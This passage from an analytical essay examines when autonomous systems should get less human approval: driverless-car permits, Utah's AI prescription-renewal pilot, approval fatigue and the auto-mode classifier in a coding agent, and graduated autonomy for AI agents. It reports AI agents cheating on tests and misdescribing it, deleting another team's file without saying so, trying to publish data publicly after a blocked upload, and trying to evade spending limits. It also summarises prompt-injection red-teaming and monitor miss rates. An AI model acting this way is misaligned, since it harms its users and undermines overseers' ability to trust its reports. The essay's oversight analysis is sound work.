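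The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. The rules require no new period of clean driving, just as the FAA required no new service record for the redesigned Trent 1000 blades.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's published record is far stronger than Cruise's was. Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. "Rider-only" means nobody was at the wheel. They compared Waymo's crashes up to January 2025, taken from reports that companies must file with the federal government, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with a deployed airbag, and with a suspected serious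 injury or death. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% interval 87% to 99%).

Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 127 million miles, driven up to September 2025. It reported 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 80% fewer with any injury.

Waymo provides the mileage, chooses the comparison and employs the researchers, so outsiders have good reason to test its methods. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which federal researchers estimate are about 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be 68% of the figure Waymo uses, and the reduction would shrink from 80% to about 71%. That is still a large difference, and only a much bigger error would reverse the result.

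Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Comparing Waymo with that average is fair if its cars replace typical traffic, but it does not show that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo staff partly addresses this. Waymo's cars had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. The reduction was still 90% when Waymo was compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment. Insurance claims also give some indication of who was at fault, which a plain count of crashes does not.

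A record of 127 million miles is too short to compare death rates. At the human rate, we would expect about 1.3 deaths over that distance, so a total of zero, one or two would be almost no evidence of a difference. Waymo's cars have also been in fatal crashes that other drivers seem to have caused. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. With so few deaths, the total depends heavily on whether such crashes are counted.

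A crash comparison also misses dangerous driving that injures no one. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented about 20 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus without injuring anyone.

### The freeway restriction

Almost all the driving behind these results was on city streets. Waymo began taking the public on freeways in November 2025, after the period the comparison covers. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The restriction applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

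Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow all lanes at once. The DMV found an imminent hazard and barred Waymo from California freeways, the second halt to its freeway rides in the state that year, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The DMV's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

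This demotion is better targeted than the Cruise suspension because the DMV withdrew only the permission that Waymo's record did not support. Waymo's good record on city streets still counts there.

A general mileage requirement also reveals little about how a car handles a particular danger. Under the 2026 rules, a company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must drive 25,000 test miles, half the number required for a first permit. Suppose a car meets an active work zone once every 1,000 miles. It would meet about 25 in testing, and if it mishandled one in every hundred, it would have a 78% chance of getting through all 25 without a mistake. Requiring the car to pass a few hundred work zones, some of them staged on a closed track, would be a much stronger test than a mileage total.

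### Whether old miles count after a software update

A company must drive 50,000 miles under the right permit and throughout the intended conditions to reach the next stage, but miles driven with earlier versions of the software count. It must list the software version of each test car when it applies for a permit. It needs a fresh approval to change the level of automation, the type of road, the area, the hours or the model of vehicle, to lift a stated restriction, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. New software needs a fresh approval only if it makes one of these changes. The DMV requires companies with deployed cars to keep updating them, for safety and to follow changes in traffic law.

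Starting the count again after every update would be unworkable. It would also discourage companies from fixing faults, since each repair would cost them their record. But counting every old mile in full assumes that no update makes the car worse. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives new software monthly. Even if nobody dies, the current version's own record can never bring the upper bound below 30 deaths per 100 million miles. Any stronger claim depends on an argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. (Developers of AI agents face the same difficulty when they replace the underlying model.)

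Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why that argument needs checking. After the company updated its software to correct the problem, Austin's school district counted five more violations in November 2025, and Waymo then issued a recall. An update can also spread a new fault to every car at once, whereas a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines of an aircraft endangers only that aircraft.

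A company can limit this danger by testing each new version in situations that earlier versions handled badly, and then releasing it to a few cars before the rest. The DMV could check the results more easily if it knew how far each version had driven. It asks for mileage by vehicle, and also by permit for test cars, but not by software version. It can ask for the version number after an incident, but that doesn't show how many miles the version had driven safely.

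## Human approval of AI actions that already loosens

A driverless car moves too fast for anyone to approve each manoeuvre, but an AI system that renews prescriptions or writes software can wait for a person's approval, though this takes time and money. In Utah, a state agency specified in advance when an AI system could start renewing prescriptions without a physician's approval. Users of coding agents, which write and run software, mostly decided for themselves how much to approve, until a major supplier changed the default in 2026.

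### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI. In October 2025 the state signed a 12-month agreement with the health technology company Doctronic, extendable once by up to a year. Doctronic's system began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The terms appear in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title.

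A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current prescription. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

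The agreement covers 192 drugs, from vitamin D and melatonin to the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. A physician must approve renewals for the first 250 patients in total. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, incorrectly reports the requirement as 250 renewals in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 reviewed renewals across the agreement's nine classes.

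For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after the system has issued it. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Utah has authorised other pilots with similar stages. In one, Legion's system renews psychiatric medicines under terms the Utah Department of Commerce has published. In another, Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

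| Company and task | Physician approves each prescription | Physician reviews each one afterwards | Later checks | Upper bound on error rate after a clean first stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | 1.2% |
| Legion, renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | 1.2% |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly sample | 3% |

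The last column applies the 3/*n* rule, counting one prescription per patient. For Doctronic, the upper bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. That bound might be low enough for vitamin D, but not for a blood thinner, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over the nine drug classes, each class would have about 28, and a class with no errors would still have an upper bound of about 10%. Nolla's smaller first stage is easier to defend because its system can choose only from approved treatments that go on the skin.

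If Doctronic's true error rate were 1.2%, the system would issue about 12 mistaken renewals to the next 1,000 patients before a physician reviewed the prescriptions. Prompt review could still limit the harm. If the system made no errors across all 1,250 patients, the upper bound on its error rate would fall to 0.24%.

The monthly sample is a much weaker check. If the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and five are wrong, a 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 41% chance.

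### Reports without a pass mark

Doctronic has to report every month how many renewals its system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm to a patient that it becomes aware of, but it may not learn of every case. A patient who has a bad reaction weeks later may go to a different doctor and never tell Doctronic.

Doctronic's agreement with the state lists physician agreement with the system as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. Legion's terms require physicians to agree with more than 98% of its system's decisions on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Either Doctronic or the state can end their agreement at any time, for any reason. The state can also change or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response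 to Board Concerns* (2026). No published figure would require officials to stop the pilot.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises results that Utah released in May 2026 from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered this overcautious in 31% of them.

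A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. Counting approval by either physician raised the approval rate to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This rate is biased in the system's favor, because only objections got a second opinion, and another physician might have objected to some of the approved cases. The second physician also upheld about a third of the objections, far more than the 9% of cases physicians objected to in general, so many of the objections probably had some merit.

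Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% threshold, but that doesn't prove the system is unsafe. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that physicians agreed with the system as often as with each other. If so, a competent doctor might also miss the 98% threshold. A limit on disagreements that could seriously harm a patient would be more useful.

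The state has some of the data for such a limit. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement it reported as "minor-to-moderate" or lower, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then. However, a physician was approving every prescription, so the record reflects the physician's checks as well as the system's performance, as with a supervised learner driver.

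Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal based on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might miss it too. The state has since started an independent review. It matters who conducts that review and whether the reviewers can see the patient's full medical record or speak to the patient.

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been overcautious. This would help patients but also change the system that the first 250 cases are meant to test. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" for a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

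### Doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board advises the department that licenses doctors, but its members learned of the pilot from the news. On 20 April 2026 the board recommended suspending the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The signers warned that patients who keep renewing a medicine without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

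The state refused the next day because a physician was still approving every renewal. That reason is sound for the first stage but not for the later ones. The American College of Physicians made its objection more precise in June, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until it had independently validated evidence of their safety. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that human review would become episodic instead of continuous. This is true of any sampling scheme, and whether it is acceptable depends on the error rate and the sample size.

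Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thought the pilot deserved analysis, "not dismissal out of hand". She criticised the pilot for having no plan for independent evaluation, and Doctronic for disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

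The state acted on several of these points. It arranged outside validation, tightened requirements on medical records and continuity of care, had the liability terms clarified, removed one drug from the list and formed a working group with the medical board. But Mello's warning about scope still applies, because Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs and the state told the board it had about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate.

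Doctronic has a commercial reason to want to end physician review, because it charges patients $4 for a renewal, which pays for very little of a doctor's time. In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The same report described the pilot's oversight board as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The state did consult doctors before the launch, and it gave little sign of rushing on the company's behalf, since it kept the pilot in its first stage longer than was expected that summer.

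### Permission prompts in coding agents

The reviewing physicians in Utah wanted more information in 9% of cases, which suggests they were reading what they approved. It is less clear that users of coding agents do. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to show the user a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who see many such prompts stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

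Users can reduce the number of approval prompts by writing "allow rules", which approve certain commands in advance, or by clicking "don't ask again". They can also switch to a bypass mode, which removes all prompts. A safer option is a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes cannot affect anything important, but it takes work to set up and interferes with tasks that need outside access.

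An allow rule can be much broader than it looks. A user who approves every command that starts with "python" may only want the agent to run tests. But a Python program can also delete files or send them to a stranger, so the rule permits nearly anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allowed every such command and another 43% had rules that amounted to almost the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

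### What changes with experience

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The comparison covered interactive sessions by users who had signed up after 19 September 2025.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.) One explanation is that these experienced users had stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead. Part of the increase is almost automatic, because a user who is asked to approve an action can refuse it then and has less need to interrupt.

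The growth in automatic sessions probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If the only change were from 20% to 40% automatic sessions, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in those sessions and only 1% in the others to produce the observed rise. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, or recognise sooner when it is going wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that interruptions increased little compared with the agent's freedom.

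A user has to be watching to interrupt at the right moment, and few people will watch a screen closely for over 45 minutes. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Anthropic interpreted the gradual shift as "a steady accumulation of trust", but noted that some users may have been adjusting the default settings to their taste. The comparison also has a selection problem, because someone who loses a week's work to the agent may give up long before session 750. This leaves a larger share of lucky or careful users in the experienced group.

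Even an accident-free personal record is weak evidence of safety. A user who has had no serious accident in 750 sessions can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above one in 250 sessions. At five sessions a day, there could still be an accident every ten weeks of work. The evidence is even weaker if the user approved most actions by hand.

Anthropic argued that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. The Decoder reported that it cited an estimate by METR, an independent AI evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That is an impressive level of ability, but the estimate is little help in deciding whether to drop approval because it doesn't measure how much harm the failures cause. They may all be harmless, or a few may do serious damage, such as deleting a database.

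### How closely people read the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfectly attentive user would do the same if 97% of the proposed actions were fine, so the rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, such as a design they dislike, so the gap suggests but doesn't prove that users read permission prompts less carefully.

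Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode, Anthropic's automatic replacement for the prompts.

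| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 (13.6%) of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% when the command came early in a session but about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. That decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue here, though the testers who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start.

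The 13.6% probably understates how careful developers are with their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that a test environment was harmless. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But even if real developers caught three times that share, they would still miss more than half.

The table also shows that a tired person adds little to an automatic check. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, testers caught only six, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, testers would have caught about 16. Keeping both checks would have raised the detection rate only from 89% to 89.6%.

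### What auto mode decides

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier separate from the agent automatically checks each action. It is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and it lets the rest through without human approval.

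When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the agent cannot make progress. The user's own allow rules still apply, except for very broad ones like the Python rule. The classifier is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants one done has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

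In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. A person clicking through prompts could easily have approved it as one more upload.

The published error rates vary with the test. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands. In another test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had used: Apollo had kept one set secret, and the new version caught about half of the attacks in that set that the old one had missed. Neither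 test measures the miss rate in everyday use, where dangerous actions are less contrived and much rarer.

Another test concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if every attempt was independent, and about 4% if the ten repeats of each scenario added nothing new. The test is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of the attacks worked against Claude with no check. Against OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, 5.8% succeeded with its own automatic review on and 19% with full access.

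Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not give a rate of harm per session or per action across all use.

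On this evidence, auto mode is very likely safer than a distracted person. But if its classifier fails to recognise a type of dangerous command, such commands can get through for every user until Anthropic fixes the classifier, not just on the one project that an inattentive developer would endanger.

### Convenience and commercial pressure

Users seem to rely very little on measured reliability when they loosen checks. Before auto mode, users who switched to bypass mode had no error rate to consult, so they acted on their impression of past sessions and a strong wish to stop clicking. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Users like these would otherwise have no check, so an automatic one is an improvement even if it misses one dangerous command in ten.

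Anthropic benefits when its agents ask less often. It says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models for long tasks running for hours, and it reports that business customers who use the mode propose about 25% more code changes, though those customers may have been more productive anyway. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the classifier needs, which removes one reason to turn the check off. This doesn't make its safety figures wrong, but Anthropic ran or paid for most of the tests and chose to compare auto mode with the kind of approval that works worst.

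The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests also testing a setup in which people review fewer, larger decisions and an automatic check handles routine commands. Anthropic's advice is already close to this, since it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An experiment like the one with paid testers could measure whether people who see five important prompts a day catch more of the dangerous actions than people who see a hundred trivial ones.

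## Could an AI agent's record justify fewer approvals?

Several proposals from 2026 would make the decision to drop approvals depend on how well the agent has performed.

The proposal with the widest support came out of a meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from AI developers, government institutes and universities. They accepted that people cannot approve every action in a long task, and agreed that approval requirements may relax as agents demonstrate reliability. They said developers should use performance data to decide when to relax the requirements, and organisations that use agents should match approvals to how risky and reversible each action is. The proposal is only a principle and doesn't specify how long a record must be or what would bring the approvals back.

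### Promotion one skill at a time

Weber and Taneja (2026) turn the same idea into explicit rules in *The Digital Apprentice*. They work at Pheo, a company that builds this kind of system. Under their rules, an agent has a separate stage for each skill, so it might answer customers' questions alone while a person still approves its refunds.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the person does |
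| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Watch people work, without producing anything | Sets the example |
| Sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Propose outputs for real use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Act alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

A person can end the observation stage on their own judgment after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on the correction rate. The system divides the agent's outputs for one skill into windows of *N* consecutive outputs and calculates, for each window,

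correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct / *N*.

The agent moves up a stage only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The rate is at or below a fixed threshold.
- A set share of its outputs reaches a minimum quality score, if a validated automatic scorer exists.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

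The system moves the skill down a stage, without waiting for a human decision, when the correction rate passes a separate limit or the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. To move back up, the agent has to meet every condition again and obtain a new authorisation.

Read literally, the requirement to improve holds back a perfect agent until it makes some mistakes and recovers, because an agent with no corrections three windows ago cannot do better now. An agent can also easily meet the requirement by luck. If its true correction rate stays at 2% and each window has 100 outputs, it will have fewer corrections than three windows earlier about 40% of the time. The fixed threshold therefore matters much more, but Weber and Taneja do not give its value or the size of the window.

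The pilot did not test the promotion rules. An AI judge scored an agent's professional advice on six qualities, using 40 to 60 prompts for each condition. When the topics changed, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, then recovered after the system switched to another way of generating answers. The score for giving a clear next step was only 0.770, a bigger problem that the average obscured.

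*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers customers a design that gives an agent a score out of 100 for its last 50 actions. The agent moves to a higher stage if the score stays above a threshold for the whole window, and moves down at once if its safety score falls too low. At the top stage it has full access, and people only audit its work afterwards.

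Fifty clean actions support an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in every 20 actions has an 8% chance of completing 50 without one. Fifty clean actions are therefore far too weak a test for an agent that can delete customers' accounts, one of the uses AWS mentions. A short window is much better suited to demotion, where the aim is to react quickly.

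### Measures beyond the correction rate

A correction rate comes from requests that each happened once, so it can't show whether the agent would have handled the same request differently the next day. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
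- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or a customer words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

The consistency of an agent's outcomes on a single task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, but one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36.

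Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. In simulated airline customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The test had only 26 tasks, and the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but handling refunds is evidently not trivial for an agent.

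They leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They also want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful when someone checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the general question of whether a bank's agent is reliable with a narrow claim that a test can refute. (Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks.) Each claim covers one installed agent, including its model version, tools and access rights. It specifies how independently the agent works, on what kind of business, which actions it may take, and what controls limit it. Failing a minimum safety condition blocks the claim, however good the agent's average performance.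 The claim expires after a set period, or sooner if the setup changes significantly.

A bank that wanted to claim its agent is 99.9% reliable would therefore have to specify the version, the task and the human review. It could claim, for example, that a particular version issues refunds of up to $20 on card purchases, with a person reviewing anything larger, and that fewer than one refund in 1,000 is wrong.

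### Three thousand refunds

Suppose an agent proposes refunds for an online shop, and staff have approved its last 3,000 proposals without correcting any. The upper bound on its error rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the shop stops approving refunds and issues 10,000 a month, it should expect at most 10 wrong ones a month on average. This assumes that staff would have noticed every mistake and that the refunds are independent.

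The shop also needs to know what the approvals cost. Suppose each takes a minute of someone's time, worth 50 cents, and the shop loses the full amount of any wrong refund.

| | $20 refunds | $20,000 refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss a month without approval, at the upper bound | $200 | $200,000 |
| Cost of approving all 10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Clean approvals needed before the loss is no more than the cost | 120 | 120,000 |

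The last row comes from setting the two costs equal for a single refund. After *n* clean approvals, the expected loss on a refund of value *L* is at most 3*L*/*n*. This equals the cost of an approval, *c*, when

*n* = 3*L*/*c*.

For $20 refunds, *n* is 3 × 20/0.5, or 120. The shop could have stopped approving them long before the 3,000th.

For $20,000 refunds, 3,000 clean approvals are far too few. The upper bound is pessimistic, but even if the true error rate were a tenth of it, the shop would lose $20,000 a month to save $5,000. The shop would also struggle to build a longer record. Few shops issue 10,000 refunds of that size in a month, and one that issued 20 a month would need 500 years to reach 120,000.

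The record for small refunds can't replace the missing record for large ones. If 30 of the 3,000 refunds were for $20,000, those 30 by themselves support an upper bound of about 10%. A large refund may depend on a negotiated contract or a disputed delivery, which the agent rarely encounters in ordinary orders.

Reversibility matters as well as size. Hsu and colleagues class any executed payment as irreversible, but a shop can absorb a lost $20 more easily than the loss of its only copy of its customers' records, which it cannot absorb at all. An agent might have reason to delete such data only a few times a year, so it will never build up a useful record, and nobody can reliably estimate *L*. The shop should keep requiring approval for such deletions or make them reversible, for example by keeping deleted data for 30 days. It could also hold each refund for a day before sending the money.

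The shop should count finished refunds instead of the steps within them. Alenezi (2026) points out in *From Determinism to Delegation* that an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right has only a 36% chance of completing 20 dependent steps without an error. A good record on individual steps or short tasks is therefore weak evidence of reliability on long ones.

### Random checks and a rule for demotion

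Once the shop stops requiring approval for refunds, staff stop correcting them too, so the correction rate falls to zero even if the agent gets worse. A rule that automatically demotes the agent based on that rate would then never take effect. The shop needs a new source of data, and the simplest is for someone to check a random 5% of refunds. At 10,000 refunds a month, that is 500 checks, costing $250. The agent must not be able to tell which refunds a person will check.

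A simple rule would be to investigate after one wrong refund in the month's sample and to require approval for every refund again after two.

| True share of refunds that are wrong | Monthly loss at $20 each | Chance of demotion in a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | $40 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | $200 | 9% |
| 0.5% | $1,000 | 71% |
| 1% | $2,000 | 96% |

The rule rarely demotes a good agent and usually catches one that has become much worse. On cost alone, the shop could tolerate even a 1% error rate, since the errors would cost less than approving everything. But a tenfold rise above the old upper bound means something has changed, and the shop doesn't yet know whether it will get worse.

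Unlike the FAA, the shop can reasonably demote the agent automatically, because a false alarm only means that staff approve refunds again while someone looks for the cause. It should also demote the agent after a single event of certain kinds, such as an attempt to get around its spending limit. If the shop finds and fixes the cause, tests of the fix may be enough to promote the agent again. If it never finds the cause, the agent should have to build a new record.

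If the shop uses another AI system to do the checking, it needs to know how much that system misses. The UK's AI Security Institute used an automatic monitor to look for AI models cheating in its tests, and staff compared the monitor's results with cases they had found by hand. The institute treats its published cheating rates as minimum figures because the monitor may have missed some cases.

The shop should take its figures from the payment system, where the agent can't edit them, rather than from the agent's own account of its work. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models in those tests cheated, and when testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

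### Reviewers who barely look

A bad agent can get 3,000 clean approvals if staff approve refunds without reading them. In Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue, paid testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands. If the shop's staff did no better, their 3,000 approvals would support an upper bound on the agent's error rate of about 0.7% instead of 0.1%.

At that rate the shop could lose about $1,500 a month on $20 refunds, which is still less than the approvals cost. Approvals that miss six mistakes in seven are also worth much less than the shop pays for them. So the objection hardly weakens the case for letting small refunds through without approval. For $20,000 refunds, the same rate raises the possible loss to about $1.5 million a month, so the shop should keep its approvals and make them more careful.

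The best reply is to measure how many mistakes the reviewers catch. The shop can mix 100 deliberately wrong proposals in with the 3,000 real ones and block payment on the planted ones. If staff catch 90 of them, the upper bound on the agent's error rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, or staff will learn to spot the fakes.

Hsu and colleagues recommend such tests, along with checks on how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If people approve by reflex, the bank must classify the agent as working with less supervision than its settings indicate. AWS's design is more vulnerable to careless reviewers. The share of actions they reject sets a ceiling on the agent's safety score, so a reviewer who never rejects anything never lowers that ceiling.

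### A new model in the same job

The 3,000 approvals are evidence about one model with one set of instructions and tools. The supplier may replace the model, and the shop's staff may rewrite the instructions.

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how much models can differ. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

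| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two OpenAI models' results are too close to tell apart with only 25 scenarios. Google's models differ much more, so a shop that swapped one Gemini model for another could get an agent that behaves very differently. Cheating in these scenarios isn't the same as issuing a wrong refund, but if a record on cheating doesn't carry over from one model to another, a record on refunds may not either.

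Changing only a model's instructions can greatly change how often it cheats. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of attempts with no warning and 8.5% with the strictest warning, but four of them cheated more when told not to. A manager who adds a warning against cheating to an agent's instructions could therefore make the agent cheat more.

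For cheap actions, the shop should restart the count. It needs only 120 clean approvals before the expected loss on $20 refunds falls below the cost of checking. Even 1,000 new approvals would take about three days and cost $500. For $20,000 refunds, restarting the count is as unworkable as it is for driverless cars, which is another reason to keep requiring approval for those refunds.

The shop can shorten the process by running the new version on the 3,000 stored requests before it goes live. Staff would review only the decisions that differ from the old ones. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, and it can't fully reproduce a conversation, because the customer would have answered differently if the agent had asked a different question.

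AWS tests every change to an agent's instructions, settings or tools in a similar way before release. It blocks the new version if the agent uses a forbidden tool even once in any of the hostile test cases. Boeing's early ETOPS programme also used tests in place of service experience, but it depended on engineers who understood why earlier engines had failed. Nobody understands AI models that well, so tests of a new agent should shorten the approval period, not replace it.

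### Copies with the same fault

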